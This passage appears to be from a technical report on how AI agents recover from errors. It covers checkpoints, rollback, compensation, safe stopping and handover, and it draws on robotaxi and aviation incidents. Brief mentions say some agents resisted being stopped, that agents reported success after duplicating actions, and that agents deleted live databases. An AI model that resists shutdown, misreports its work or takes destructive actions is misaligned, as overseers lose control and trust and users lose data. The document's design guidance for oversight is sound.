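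Xu crashed the harness 100 times, each time just after an action had taken effect. Without reconciliation, the harness duplicated no actions but could not determine the outcome of any of them. With reconciliation, it determined all 100 outcomes. The results were the same on Windows and Linux.

An agent using Stripe may also be unable to tell from a retry whether a charge went through. The first version of Stripe's API stores the result of a request, even if it is an internal server error. Retrying with the same idempotency key then returns the same error, although the charge may exist. Stripe advises looking up the charge and comparing it with the notifications that Stripe sends separately.

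Keeping reliable records slowed Xu's full version of the harness to about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. The full version also did not mark an action complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. These experiments replayed prerecorded model responses against a simulated service, so they show how the harness behaves but not how a model would react to an unresolved action.

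### Checkpoints and rollback

Retrying does little good when the agent has spent fifty steps building on a wrong assumption. The agent needs to return to the point before the mistake, which it can do if it has saved intermediate results. *Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends splitting long workflows into stages and storing the output of each, so that a failure in the last stage does not force the agent to start over.

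Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, use finer steps. Their system works as follows:

1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the harness saves a checkpoint. This contains the agent's context and the state of the files in its workspace.
2. When the agent judges that it is no longer making progress, it asks to rewind. The harness shows it a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each.
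3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which explanation turned out to be wrong.
4. The harness restores the files. It reverses later changes, brings back deleted files and removes new ones.
5. The harness cuts the agent's context back to the same point and adds the note.
6. The agent continues from there. The harness takes the results of earlier steps from its log, so it does not carry them out again.

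The harness has to restore the files and the context together. Suppose the invoice agent creates 200 drafts after step 12 and then rewinds to that step. If the harness restores only the context, the agent has no record of the drafts and may create them again. If the harness restores only the files, the drafts are gone but the context still lists them as finished, so the agent may skip those customers.

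Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out each part. They used GPT-5.4 and 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of requirements.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

An agent that rewound its context but not its files did much worse than one that never rewound. An agent that rewound both but kept no note also did much worse, perhaps because it repeated the same mistake.

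One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had to repair a software library and then produce a catalog of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. It repaired the library correctly, then ran the catalog program in the wrong mode and overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on without going back could not recreate the original damaged files. One that restarted from the beginning recovered them, but lost its repairs each time and had not finished after 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to the moment before it ran the catalog program, kept the repairs and completed the task.

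The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The 82 tasks also gave the agents unusual help: after each submission, agents received a description of the first requirement they had not met. An agent with a silent error gets no such message and may never ask to rewind.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses that weakness with a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, examines the run at intervals and when the agent asks. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

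Both systems restore the earlier state and keep a lesson from the failed attempt, but Yu and colleagues are stricter about what the lesson may contain. Their system keeps knowledge about the environment and the history of past attempts, but relies on the restored context for the current state. After the invoice agent rewinds, "Column C already includes tax" is still true, but "I have finished 200 drafts" is now false, and an agent that finds it in its notes may believe it.

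Yu and colleagues tested the method with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and the GAIA questions. Depending on the model, its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. On the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, an agent with no recovery method succeeded in 67.9% of tasks. Reflection without rollback raised this to 70.5%, rollback without reflection to 69.4%, and the two together to 76.8%. The full method did worse than a competing method only once, on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it scored 50.7% and an agent that only reflected on its mistakes scored 52.6%. Yu and colleagues think the 24-step limit left the agent too few steps to benefit from rollback.

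AgentRewind's 25.6-point gain can't be compared directly with the other system's much smaller one, because the two studies used different models, tasks and limits, and neither tested the systems against each other. AgentRewind's agents had no fixed limit on steps, which favors any method that uses extra steps for a second attempt.

Neither method can restore everything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a harness can always cut back an agent's context but can only partly restore the outside world. AgentRewind restores files in the workspace but cannot reverse a payment or a message. If the agent rewinds past the $1,200 charge, the customer has still paid, but the restored context has no record of the payment, so the agent may charge the customer again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents repeating irreversible actions in this way after restarts. A harness can guard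 against this by keeping a list of outside actions, leaving the list unchanged during a rollback, and showing it to the agent afterwards.

### Sagas and compensation

When an agent cannot erase an action, it may be able to compensate with another, such as refunding a wrong charge. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem applied this idea to databases in 1987. A database can normally treat a group of changes as a single transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all, but this becomes impractical when the work takes hours or involves several companies. They proposed splitting such work into a chain of smaller transactions, called a saga, and giving each one a compensating action.

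The subscription renewal could be a saga of four steps:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve the customer's software licenses | Release the licenses |
| Charge $1,200 | Refund $1,200 |
| Extend the contract by a year | Restore the old end date |
| Email a confirmation | Email a correction |

If extending the contract fails, the harness refunds the money and releases the licenses. Other people can see each step as soon as it is complete, so for a while the customer's bank statement shows a charge for an extension that did not happen.

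The email comes last because sending a correction is worse than never sending the wrong message. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the pivot. Steps before the pivot need a compensating action, while steps after it must be safe to repeat because the system can only reach a consistent result by finishing them. arc42's *Saga pattern*, from a software architecture project, lists placing an email or payout before the pivot as a typical design mistake.

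Compensation should not always start at the first failure. In an example from Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a customer has booked three flights but the hotel is full. Canceling the flights is possible, but a room in another hotel is probably better, and Microsoft recommends letting the customer decide. Compensation can also be incomplete, as when canceled flights bring only a partial refund.

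A compensating action can itself fail. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, describes a bank that credits the wrong account and tries to take the money back after the owner has withdrawn it. The bank may have to overdraw the account or try to collect the debt. In the renewal, the refund might fail because the customer has closed the card. The customer has then paid $1,200 and has no contract, a result that neither finishing nor undoing the saga would have produced.

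Microsoft advises recording each completed step of the compensation so that the harness can continue from the step that failed. Each compensating action should also be idempotent. Otherwise, if the confirmation of a refund is lost, the harness could retry and issue a second refund. If repeated attempts fail, the harness should alert a person and include the details needed to fix the problem by hand.

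A less obvious failure occurs when a refund runs before the charge it is meant to reverse. arc42 warns that a charge may time out, trigger a refund, and then go through late. The refund has nothing to reverse, and the saga has ended by the time the charge arrives. Developers can test for this by delivering the refund before the charge and checking that the final balance is correct. There is little evidence on how agents handle any of these cases. UndoBench lists faults during compensation among its fault types, but Sah and colleagues did not test them.

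Developers also have to decide whether to rely on the agent to work out the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues against simply telling the agent to undo its work after a failure, because retries and errors make the context longer and more complicated, which makes the model more likely to make a mistake. The agent would have to choose a compensating action and find the right account and amount when its record is least reliable. In the design that Microsoft describes, the software stores the compensating action as each step succeeds, so after a failure it only has to read the list.

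Storing the reason for each action helps as well. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If each invoice were linked to the note about column C, the wholesaler could find every invoice that relied on the note and leave the others alone. Few systems support any of this. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined offered any way to roll back.

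### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions

An agent can plan more safely if it knows in advance which actions it could take back. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate software through its screen, uses three classes:

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A complete return to the earlier state | Ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, clearing a draft |
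| Compensatable | A new action that offsets the effect | Sending a wrong notification, then a cancellation |
| Irreversible | Neither | Deleting an account's archives, completing a financial settlement |

Whether an action can be undone often depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Overwriting a file, for example, is reversible only if there is a saved copy. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent already has permission to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

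They applied a five-level version of this classification to 536 tools that agents can use, and found it hard to classify actions reliably. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance, the ratings matched the draft labels for only 75, and most of the others were rated harder to undo. The disagreements were partly about what to count, such as whether a change is still reversible if it also sends someone a notification.

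Testing is more reliable than reading a tool's description. The draft label relied on the standard command for undoing a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Waghmare and Sufi found that this command did not fully restore the earlier state if the user had been in the middle of merging two versions. In a database, deleting a newly created table left behind a small internal table that had not been there before. The leftover table is probably harmless, but it means the deletion compensated for the change without exactly reversing it.

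An action's class is also a poor guide to whether it is safe to retry. In UndoBench, extending a customer's service agreement was compensatable, yet blind retry duplicated the extension every time. Notifying several systems at once was irreversible, but the service recognized repeated requests, and every competent pair recovered. A harness therefore needs information on both whether it can undo an action and whether it can safely repeat it.

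### Keeping undo possible

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on preparation. Backups are the most familiar measure, but they offer little protection against an agent's mistakes if the agent can change or delete them. An agent that clears out a folder to free space may also delete the backup stored there. The same applies to a database and its backups, and a later section looks at cases in which agents deleted live databases. It is safer to have a separate account make and store the backups, and to give the agent read access at most.

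An agent that cannot write to the backup system or start a restoration needs a person or another program to recover the data. Under Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, the action then no longer counts as one the agent can reverse by itself. For valuable data, the protection is usually worth this drawback.

The backup also has to exist before the action. Waghmare and Sufi let a backup make an action count as reversible only if the harness has confirmed the backup before the call. If saving fails, the action goes back to its original class. Only some actions can be protected this way. In recordings of agents at work, 15 of 59 additions to files met their conditions. Recovery-oriented computing researchers would add that nobody should trust a backup until someone has restored from it.

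Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. The agent's delete command hides the data, and a separate process erases it after, say, 30 days. The delay has to be longer than people usually take to discover errors. A week would be too short for the wholesaler if customers only complained about their invoices at the end of the month. The agent should not be able to shorten the delay or permanently erase the data itself.

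A staging copy keeps the agent's work separate from the original until someone has checked it. A programming agent can work on its own branch of the code, and the invoice agent can change a copy of the price list. If the work is wrong, the easiest way to undo it is to throw away the copy. Staging reduces many risky steps to one, replacing the original with the copy, so checks are most valuable at that step. Staging helps less when the task consists of outside actions, such as real payments, that can't be tried on a copy first.

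Narrow permissions limit how much there is to undo, as in the earlier example of an account that can draft invoices but not send them. Stripe similarly recommends giving keys only the permissions a program needs. An agent that renews subscriptions might be allowed to create and look up charges, but not to change the bank account that receives the money. To compensate for a mistaken charge, the agent would also need permission to issue refunds, which gives it another way to lose money. The harness could hold that permission instead and refund only charges recorded in its own ledger.

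### Damage that an undo leaves or causes

Restoring an earlier state can destroy work that other people have done since. For example, an agent might edit a shared document in the morning and discover its mistake in the afternoon. If a colleague added two pages at noon, restoring the version from before the agent's edit deletes them. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files, restoring the whole file erased the later work every time someone else had edited it. In their database tests, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original state, so a comparison with that state would not have detected the loss.

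One safeguard is to restore the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. Another is to merge the versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping the colleague's. In the same tests, merging worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the program left the conflict for someone to resolve. Microsoft similarly advises that a compensating action in a business system should work from the present state, because restoring old values may overwrite changes made by others.

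Undoing an action also does not correct what people have since done based on the error. If a wrong price stays on the price list for a month, the wholesaler may have used it in its accounts, tax return and stock orders, and correcting the list does not correct those.

Some email systems can withdraw unopened messages, but no technique can undo a disclosure once someone has read the information, such as another customer's bank details. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberately sending content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

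An undo button can hide the fact that some actions can't be reversed. If a screen offers to "roll back" a task that included sending an email, a user may reasonably assume the email will be taken back too. *Task-State Governance* proposes a preview that lists the steps the system would restore and marks those it cannot reverse. The user can then decide what else to do, such as calling the customers whose details were sent out by mistake.

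## Stopping safely and handing over to people

When an agent can neither fix an error nor work around it, it has to stop or continue with reduced function. Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault sends it into a safe state, where it can stop without causing further harm. For example, air pressure holds a train's air brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. A fail-operational system keeps running after a fault, often with reduced service, because stopping would be dangerous. An airliner that loses an engine over the ocean, for instance, has to keep flying on the others.

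Developers can build an agent to be fail-safe or fail-operational. Suppose the wholesaler's order system goes offline, so the invoice agent can no longer check some of its totals. A fail-safe agent would stop and leave all 400 invoices unsent. A fail-operational agent might still send invoices to customers with fixed-price contracts, whose totals it can check without the order system, and hold back the rest.

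### Stopping halfway through a migration

Stopping is safe for the invoice agent because unsent drafts harm nobody, but stopping partway through other tasks can do harm. Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent to migrate its order records from one database table to another with a different layout. The agent has 60,000 orders to move. It works in batches, deleting each batch from the old table once it is in the new one, and stops after 35,000. The warehouse's software reads only the old table and the website reads only the new one, so the warehouse can't see 35,000 orders and customers can't see the other 25,000. The warehouse will miss more shipments the longer the agent stays stopped.

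This plan has no safe state in the middle, so the agent can't solve the problem by stopping more carefully. A better plan keeps the old table complete until the end:

| Stage | What a stop leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Create the new table | An empty table that no program uses |
| Make the ordering software write new orders to both tables | A complete old table, still in use |
| Copy the existing orders in batches | A partial copy, with the old table still complete and in use |
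| Switch programs to the new table one by one | Two complete tables, so either works |
| Delete the old table | No way back |

The agent can stop at any point in the first four stages, and the shipments still go out. Only the deletion is final, so a person should approve it. The wholesaler needs extra storage and some temporary code to do this.

### Minimal risk conditions in driverless cars

A driverless car also needs somewhere safe to stop. The engineering body SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car might reach one by stopping where it is, pulling over or driving on to a quieter street. The safest option depends on the surroundings, which the software may misjudge.

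On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software wrongly classified this as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise later acknowledged that this maneuver dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with injuries. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and been wrong about the car's own position.

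Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision because it clears the road. Here the fallback itself did harm because it was based on a wrong diagnosis. An agent could make a similar mistake by deleting files it thinks are corrupt when the fault is in the program that reads them. When the cause of a fault is unclear, it is safer to choose the fallback that would do the least damage if the diagnosis were wrong. The agent might therefore suspend all changes, including deletions.

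Staying still can also cause harm, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for a reply.

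In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. Its figure of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis appears to be a count of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

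Each request for confirmation was cautious, but all the cars relied on the same staff. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, the cars wait only briefly. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute, and after an hour 120 cars are waiting, the last of them for about 12 minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car. A company with hundreds of agents and one person answering their questions could have the same problem if a shared tool breaks and all the agents ask about it at once.

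Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. The stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff's system treats every car as independent.

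Waymo's freeway problems were different, because the cars failed to slow down or stop when they should have. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

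The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market. It kept its service on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. The company as a whole therefore failed operationally, in the engineers' sense, because it gave up the part of its service it could not yet run safely and continued with the rest.

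A safe state helps only if the software detects that it needs one. Waymo's June update addressed this by making cars slow down for a possible construction zone before confirming it. But slowing down may not be enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop.

### A simple controller in reserve

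The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s so that engineers could use a complex controller without having to trust it completely. A second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, stands by. A monitor checks the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state that controller couldn't keep safe. The system can stay safe even if the complex controller has undiscovered faults, as long as the monitor and the simple controller work.

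Switching in time is difficult. Suppose a complex program drives a truck towards a wall at 10 meters per second, and the simple controller can only brake, slowing the truck by 5 meters per second each second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 meters. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the truck travels one more meter between checks. The monitor must therefore switch once the wall is less than 11 meters away, or a little earlier if the truck could still be speeding up.

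For a software agent, the simple controller could be a short program in the harness that doesn't try to finish the task. It would withdraw the agent's permission to make changes, complete or discard the current batch, release any locks on the database and alert a person. During the fourth stage of the migration, it could also switch every program back to the old table. Before each of the agent's actions, the monitor would check whether the controller could still reach a safe state afterwards. Copying a batch would pass this check, but deleting the old table would not, so the harness would hold the deletion for approval.

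The truck analogy is limited because no formula can calculate a stopping distance for an action such as sending an email. Developers would have to work out each tool's effects in advance, which is probably laborious, since Waghmare and Sufi had difficulty classifying tools by how easily an agent can undo what they do. The design therefore suits agents that do narrow jobs with a few known tools better than agents that can run any command.

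A smaller language model is not a simple controller in this sense, because nobody can verify its behavior as an engineer can verify a brake controller. Switching to one still keeps a service running when the main model is unavailable. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends switching to another model in that case, for example from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3 Haiku, and telling users when quality drops.

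### What should trigger a stop

The simplest triggers are limits on attempts, time and spending. Limits on attempts multiply if several layers of software each have their own. If a tool, the harness and the agent each try a failed action up to three times, one action can produce 27 requests.

A limit can cause damage if it cuts the agent off in the middle of a change, so the agent needs to keep some steps in reserve for stopping safely. If a batch takes 10 steps, undoing it takes up to 15 and writing a report takes 5, an agent with a limit of 300 steps should start no new batch after step 270.

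A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. AWS gives example thresholds of 50% errors within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row. Once the breaker trips, the harness immediately rejects further calls, then tests the service for recovery every 30 seconds or so. AWS recommends storing the breaker's status where every agent can read it. Otherwise, a hundred agents would each have to detect the outage, and their retries would add to the load on the failing service.

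Repeated states can reveal an agent that is going in circles without repeating any command. After each attempt to fix a program, the harness can record a fingerprint of the files and the list of failing tests. If a fingerprint matches an earlier one, the agent has undone its own progress, perhaps through edits that all looked different. The harness has to leave details that always change, such as timestamps, out of the fingerprint and ignore deliberate rollbacks by the agent.

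Low confidence is the least reliable trigger for stopping. The model can output a probability that its answer is right, or the harness can run the same question several times and stop if the answers disagree. Neither method catches an error made with high confidence. The Cruise car's software acted on its wrong classification, and a language model that has misread column C may give the same wrong total every time.

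The harness should enforce all these limits itself. An instruction to stop after five attempts relies on the agent to count correctly and comply, and some agents have resisted being stopped.

### When the handover comes too late

A capable automatic system can hide a problem until it is too large for anyone to take over comfortably. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. With more thrust on the left, the plane tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot did not control the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. Meanwhile, the crew concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed.

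Eventually the autopilot reached the limit of its control and the plane began to roll. The captain disconnected the autopilot, which removed the correction it had been applying. The plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Everyone on board survived, two with serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It named overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

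The plane's wings stayed level for several minutes, giving little warning of how much correction it needed. An agent's progress report can be just as reassuring. An agent copying orders might find that the database is slowing down. It retries failed batches, then makes them smaller, then waits longer between them, and the count of copied orders keeps rising. When it runs out of steps at two in the morning, the person on call is left with a nearly full disk and a database that barely responds. Woods calls this pattern decompensation.

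To hand over earlier, the harness has to measure the agent's effort as well as its results. Woods proposes comparing a system's remaining capacity with its current and upcoming demands. Suppose the agent has 25 batches to copy and 100 steps left, so it can use at most four steps per batch. If the average rises from two steps to five, the agent will run out of steps after 20 batches. The harness can warn someone as soon as the average rises, while the agent still has 100 steps left in which to help.

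Waymo's response to the blackout was also late. The first traffic lights failed around noon, requests for confirmation surged at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need to ask less often.

### What a handover report must contain

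The person who takes over may have been asleep, or working on something else, and has not seen the previous 300 steps. A log of those steps would contain the answer but take an hour to read. For the migration, a useful report might look like this:

> The agent stopped copying orders at 02:10, with 35,000 of 60,000 copied. The old table is complete and all programs still use it. New orders go to both tables, and the disk will be full by about 09:00. One further batch timed out, and the agent does not know whether the database saved it. Smaller batches and longer waits did not help. The cause may be a backup job that started at 01:30, but the agent has not checked. Someone needs to decide before 09:00 whether to add disk space or delete the new table.

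The state of the system and the deadline come first because the reader needs them to decide whether to get up. The report then names the action whose outcome is unknown, since repeating it could duplicate orders. The report separates what the agent observed from what it suspects, so that the reader doesn't adopt a wrong diagnosis. The reader also needs to know what is still running, such as the double writing that is filling the disk, and which actions cannot be undone, though in this case there are none.

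The harness should supply the facts it can record itself, such as times, counts and unconfirmed actions. Li's agents usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action, so an agent's own account is not enough. The agent can still explain what it was trying to do.

An agent that asks a person a question also needs a deadline and a default action in case nobody answers. Waymo's cars waited at dark intersections until someone replied, which worked only while replies came quickly. The migration agent can safely wait until 09:00. After that, the harness might delete the unused copy if the wholesaler approved that step beforehand.

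People outside the company may also need to reach someone. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times during the blackout, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. A company whose agent sends emails or places orders likewise needs a contact who can stop the agent when a customer notices a problem first.

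### The cost of stopping too often

Each stop costs someone time and delays the work. Whether it is worth asking a person before an action depends on four numbers: p, the chance that the action is wrong; d, the chance that the person would notice; L, the loss if it goes ahead wrongly; and C, the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking pays when

p × d × L > C

Suppose asking a reviewer costs the wholesaler $20, the reviewer notices 80% of errors, and a wrong batch of invoices costs $4,000 to put right. The agent should ask if the chance of an error is above 20 / (0.8 × 4,000), or about 0.6%. If the agent is rewording a draft and a mistake would cost $10, it should never ask, because asking costs more than the mistake. A single confidence threshold for every action would therefore make the agent ask too often about drafts or too rarely about sending invoices.

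Frequent questions also make each one less useful and can weaken protection where it matters most. If the reviewer gets so many questions that they start approving without reading, and d falls from 80% to 20%, the threshold for the invoices rises to 2.5%.

The best public data on how often agents pause comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of these pauses and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

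| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
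| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Few of these pauses were safety stops in the sense of a minimal risk condition. Developers could have avoided some of them by granting the right access before the task began. The agent also seems to have asked too little at times, since almost a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections it lacked. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. To find out, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the agent had continued.

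Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent but step in only when something needs correcting. But they may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however closely they watched.

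Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells such agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and its data do not compare harm with and without approval. But its figures suggest that requiring approval only for irreversible actions would create much less friction. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so an agent following this rule would pause about eight times per thousand actions.

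Claude made that estimate from single actions, without seeing the rest of the task. About half of the actions were software engineering, where much of the work is easy to undo. The share would be far higher for an agent that sends 400 invoices. If the agent asked for approval 400 times, the reviewer would learn to click "approve" without checking. The agent should instead draft every invoice, then ask once, showing the reviewer the totals and a few unusual invoices to check.

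## Training agents to recover

A harness can save checkpoints and enforce limits, but the model still decides whether to question a result, go back or ask for help. Developers shape those decisions through training. In imitation learning, a model learns to reproduce examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself and becomes more likely to take the actions that earned higher rewards. Either method can produce an agent that works well when nothing goes wrong but recovers poorly from errors.

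### What flawless demonstrations leave out

Suppose the wholesaler trains its invoice agent on records of an experienced clerk's work. The clerk never doubles the tax, so no record shows anyone finding and correcting 200 wrong drafts. The agent learns only what to do in situations the clerk faced, so when its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar one, it has little training to guide it and is more likely to make another mistake.

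Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. By an earlier result of Ross and Bagnell, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

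T²ε

One factor of T arises because the learner has T chances to go wrong, and the other because a single mistake may spoil all the remaining steps. Errors do grow this fast in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before, so a mistake makes the later items wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it. With ε = 0.001, their formula gives about 4.7 wrong items on average in a sequence of 100. If each mistake affected only one item, the average would be 0.1.

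Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples from the learner's own mistakes:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about

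uTε

plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the limits are 10 for plain imitation and 0.5 for DAgger, leaving out the constant. The comparison is somewhat generous to DAgger, because a learner may find it harder to reach the same low ε in the messier situations that follow its own mistakes.

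The number u measures how recoverable the environment is. If an expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, as when drafting invoices, u stays small however long the task is. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, as when sending them, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one. Backups and staging copies lower u, so they should make an agent's mistakes less harmful during training as well as in use. Training can't lower u for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

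DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in the middle of a botched task, which is demanding when the task has hundreds of steps. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* tests a less demanding approach in which recoveries are collected once, verified and used together for training. After training on 8,577 recoveries, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 24.5% of tasks from a clean start in at least one of three attempts, up from 9.2%. Training on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows helped much less, so extra practice at those tasks does not fully explain the gain. However, the test tasks resembled the training tasks, and the agent still struggled to recover fully when it took over late in a failed run.

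### Learning to reset

An agent can also learn to undo its work while it learns to do it. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained simulated robots with two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning everything to the starting position. The reset policy also learns to estimate how well a reset would go after any given action. If the estimate for the robot's next action is too low, the program blocks that action and the reset policy takes over. A person has to step in only if the reset policy repeatedly fails.

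If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the estimate is the probability that a reset will succeed. In a small grid world, raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the robot eventually did as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running on top of a cliff needed less than about a tenth as many manual resets and learned to run better, probably because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

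Resetting also gave the robot practice in situations it would otherwise have avoided. In one task, the robot had to swing a ball into a cup. A robot that never reset could keep the ball in the cup and go on collecting reward, so it never learned to catch the ball from below.

The blocking rule resembles the Simplex design, but engineers can verify a Simplex controller, and this reset policy and its estimates are both learned. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Learning this way is acceptable in a simulator, but not when the mistake is deleting a live database. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, though breaking a wine glass does more harm than pushing a block out of reach.

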